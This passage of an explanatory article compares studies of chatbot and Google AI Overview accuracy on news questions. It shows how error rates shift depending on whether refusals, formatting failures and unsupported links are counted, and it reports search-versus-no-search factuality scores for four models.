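| Tow Center | Over 60% | Identify an article from an excerpt | An answer with wrong details about the article | Separate category | February 2025 |
| EBU and BBC | 45% | Answer a question about the news | An answer with any significant problem, including sourcing | Left out | May–June 2025 |
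| Suzgun and colleagues | 11.9% | Choose one of five answers about same-day news | A wrong choice | Counted as wrong | February 2026 |
| Oumi | 9% | Answer an obscure factual question | An overview without the right answer | Left out if no overview appeared | February 2026 |

Suppose a tool receives 100 questions. It declines ten, gets nine wrong and answers 81 correctly, but 27 of the correct answers have a link that doesn't support them. A tester who counts only the wrong answers gets an error rate of 10% (9 of the 90 answers given). A tester who also counts the refusals as errors gets 19% (19 of 100 questions). A tester who leaves out the refusals but counts the answers with bad links gets 40% (36 of 90 answers).

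Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The failure rate was 90% when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

An answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. Suzgun and colleagues classified 9.2% of the errors in their study as formatting failures, where the model had found the right information but hadn't presented it in a form the marking program could read. A person using the chatbot would have understood those answers.

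Most tests ask each question only once. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and treated inconsistency as a fault in itself. Many answers were reliable, but some were out of date, and some presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

### Waiting for an answer and getting one unasked

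People choose to open a chatbot and will usually wait while it searches, but an AI Overview appears on an ordinary results page, where people expect something within seconds. Xu and colleagues point out that many readers may not realise a machine wrote the overview. These readers may therefore be less suspicious of an error than people who chose to ask ChatGPT.

Google can leave out an overview when its systems rate their confidence in the answer as low, and the reader still has the links. Chatbots almost always answer. In the broadcasters' study, the four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Skipping questions should raise the overviews' accuracy score in any test that ignores missing answers, because some of the hardest questions may drop out.

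A chatbot can also answer without searching at all. Among the systems in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, Perplexity's Sonar always searched, while a version of GPT-4o with an optional search tool decided for each question. Amani and colleagues found enormous differences between newer models when they gave them the same 1,000 prompts. They also took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and ran them again with search switched off:

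| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality with search (out of 5) | Same prompts without search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

The scores can't be used to rank the four models, because each had picked a different set of prompts. More searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. Searching made three of the models more factual but made Claude, which searched most often, slightly less so. Claude's small decline may not be real, because judge models gave the scores, and they came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

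People using a chatbot can at least ask it to try again. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he tells them to look at the evidence and sources again. Someone reading an AI Overview has to switch to AI Mode to do this.
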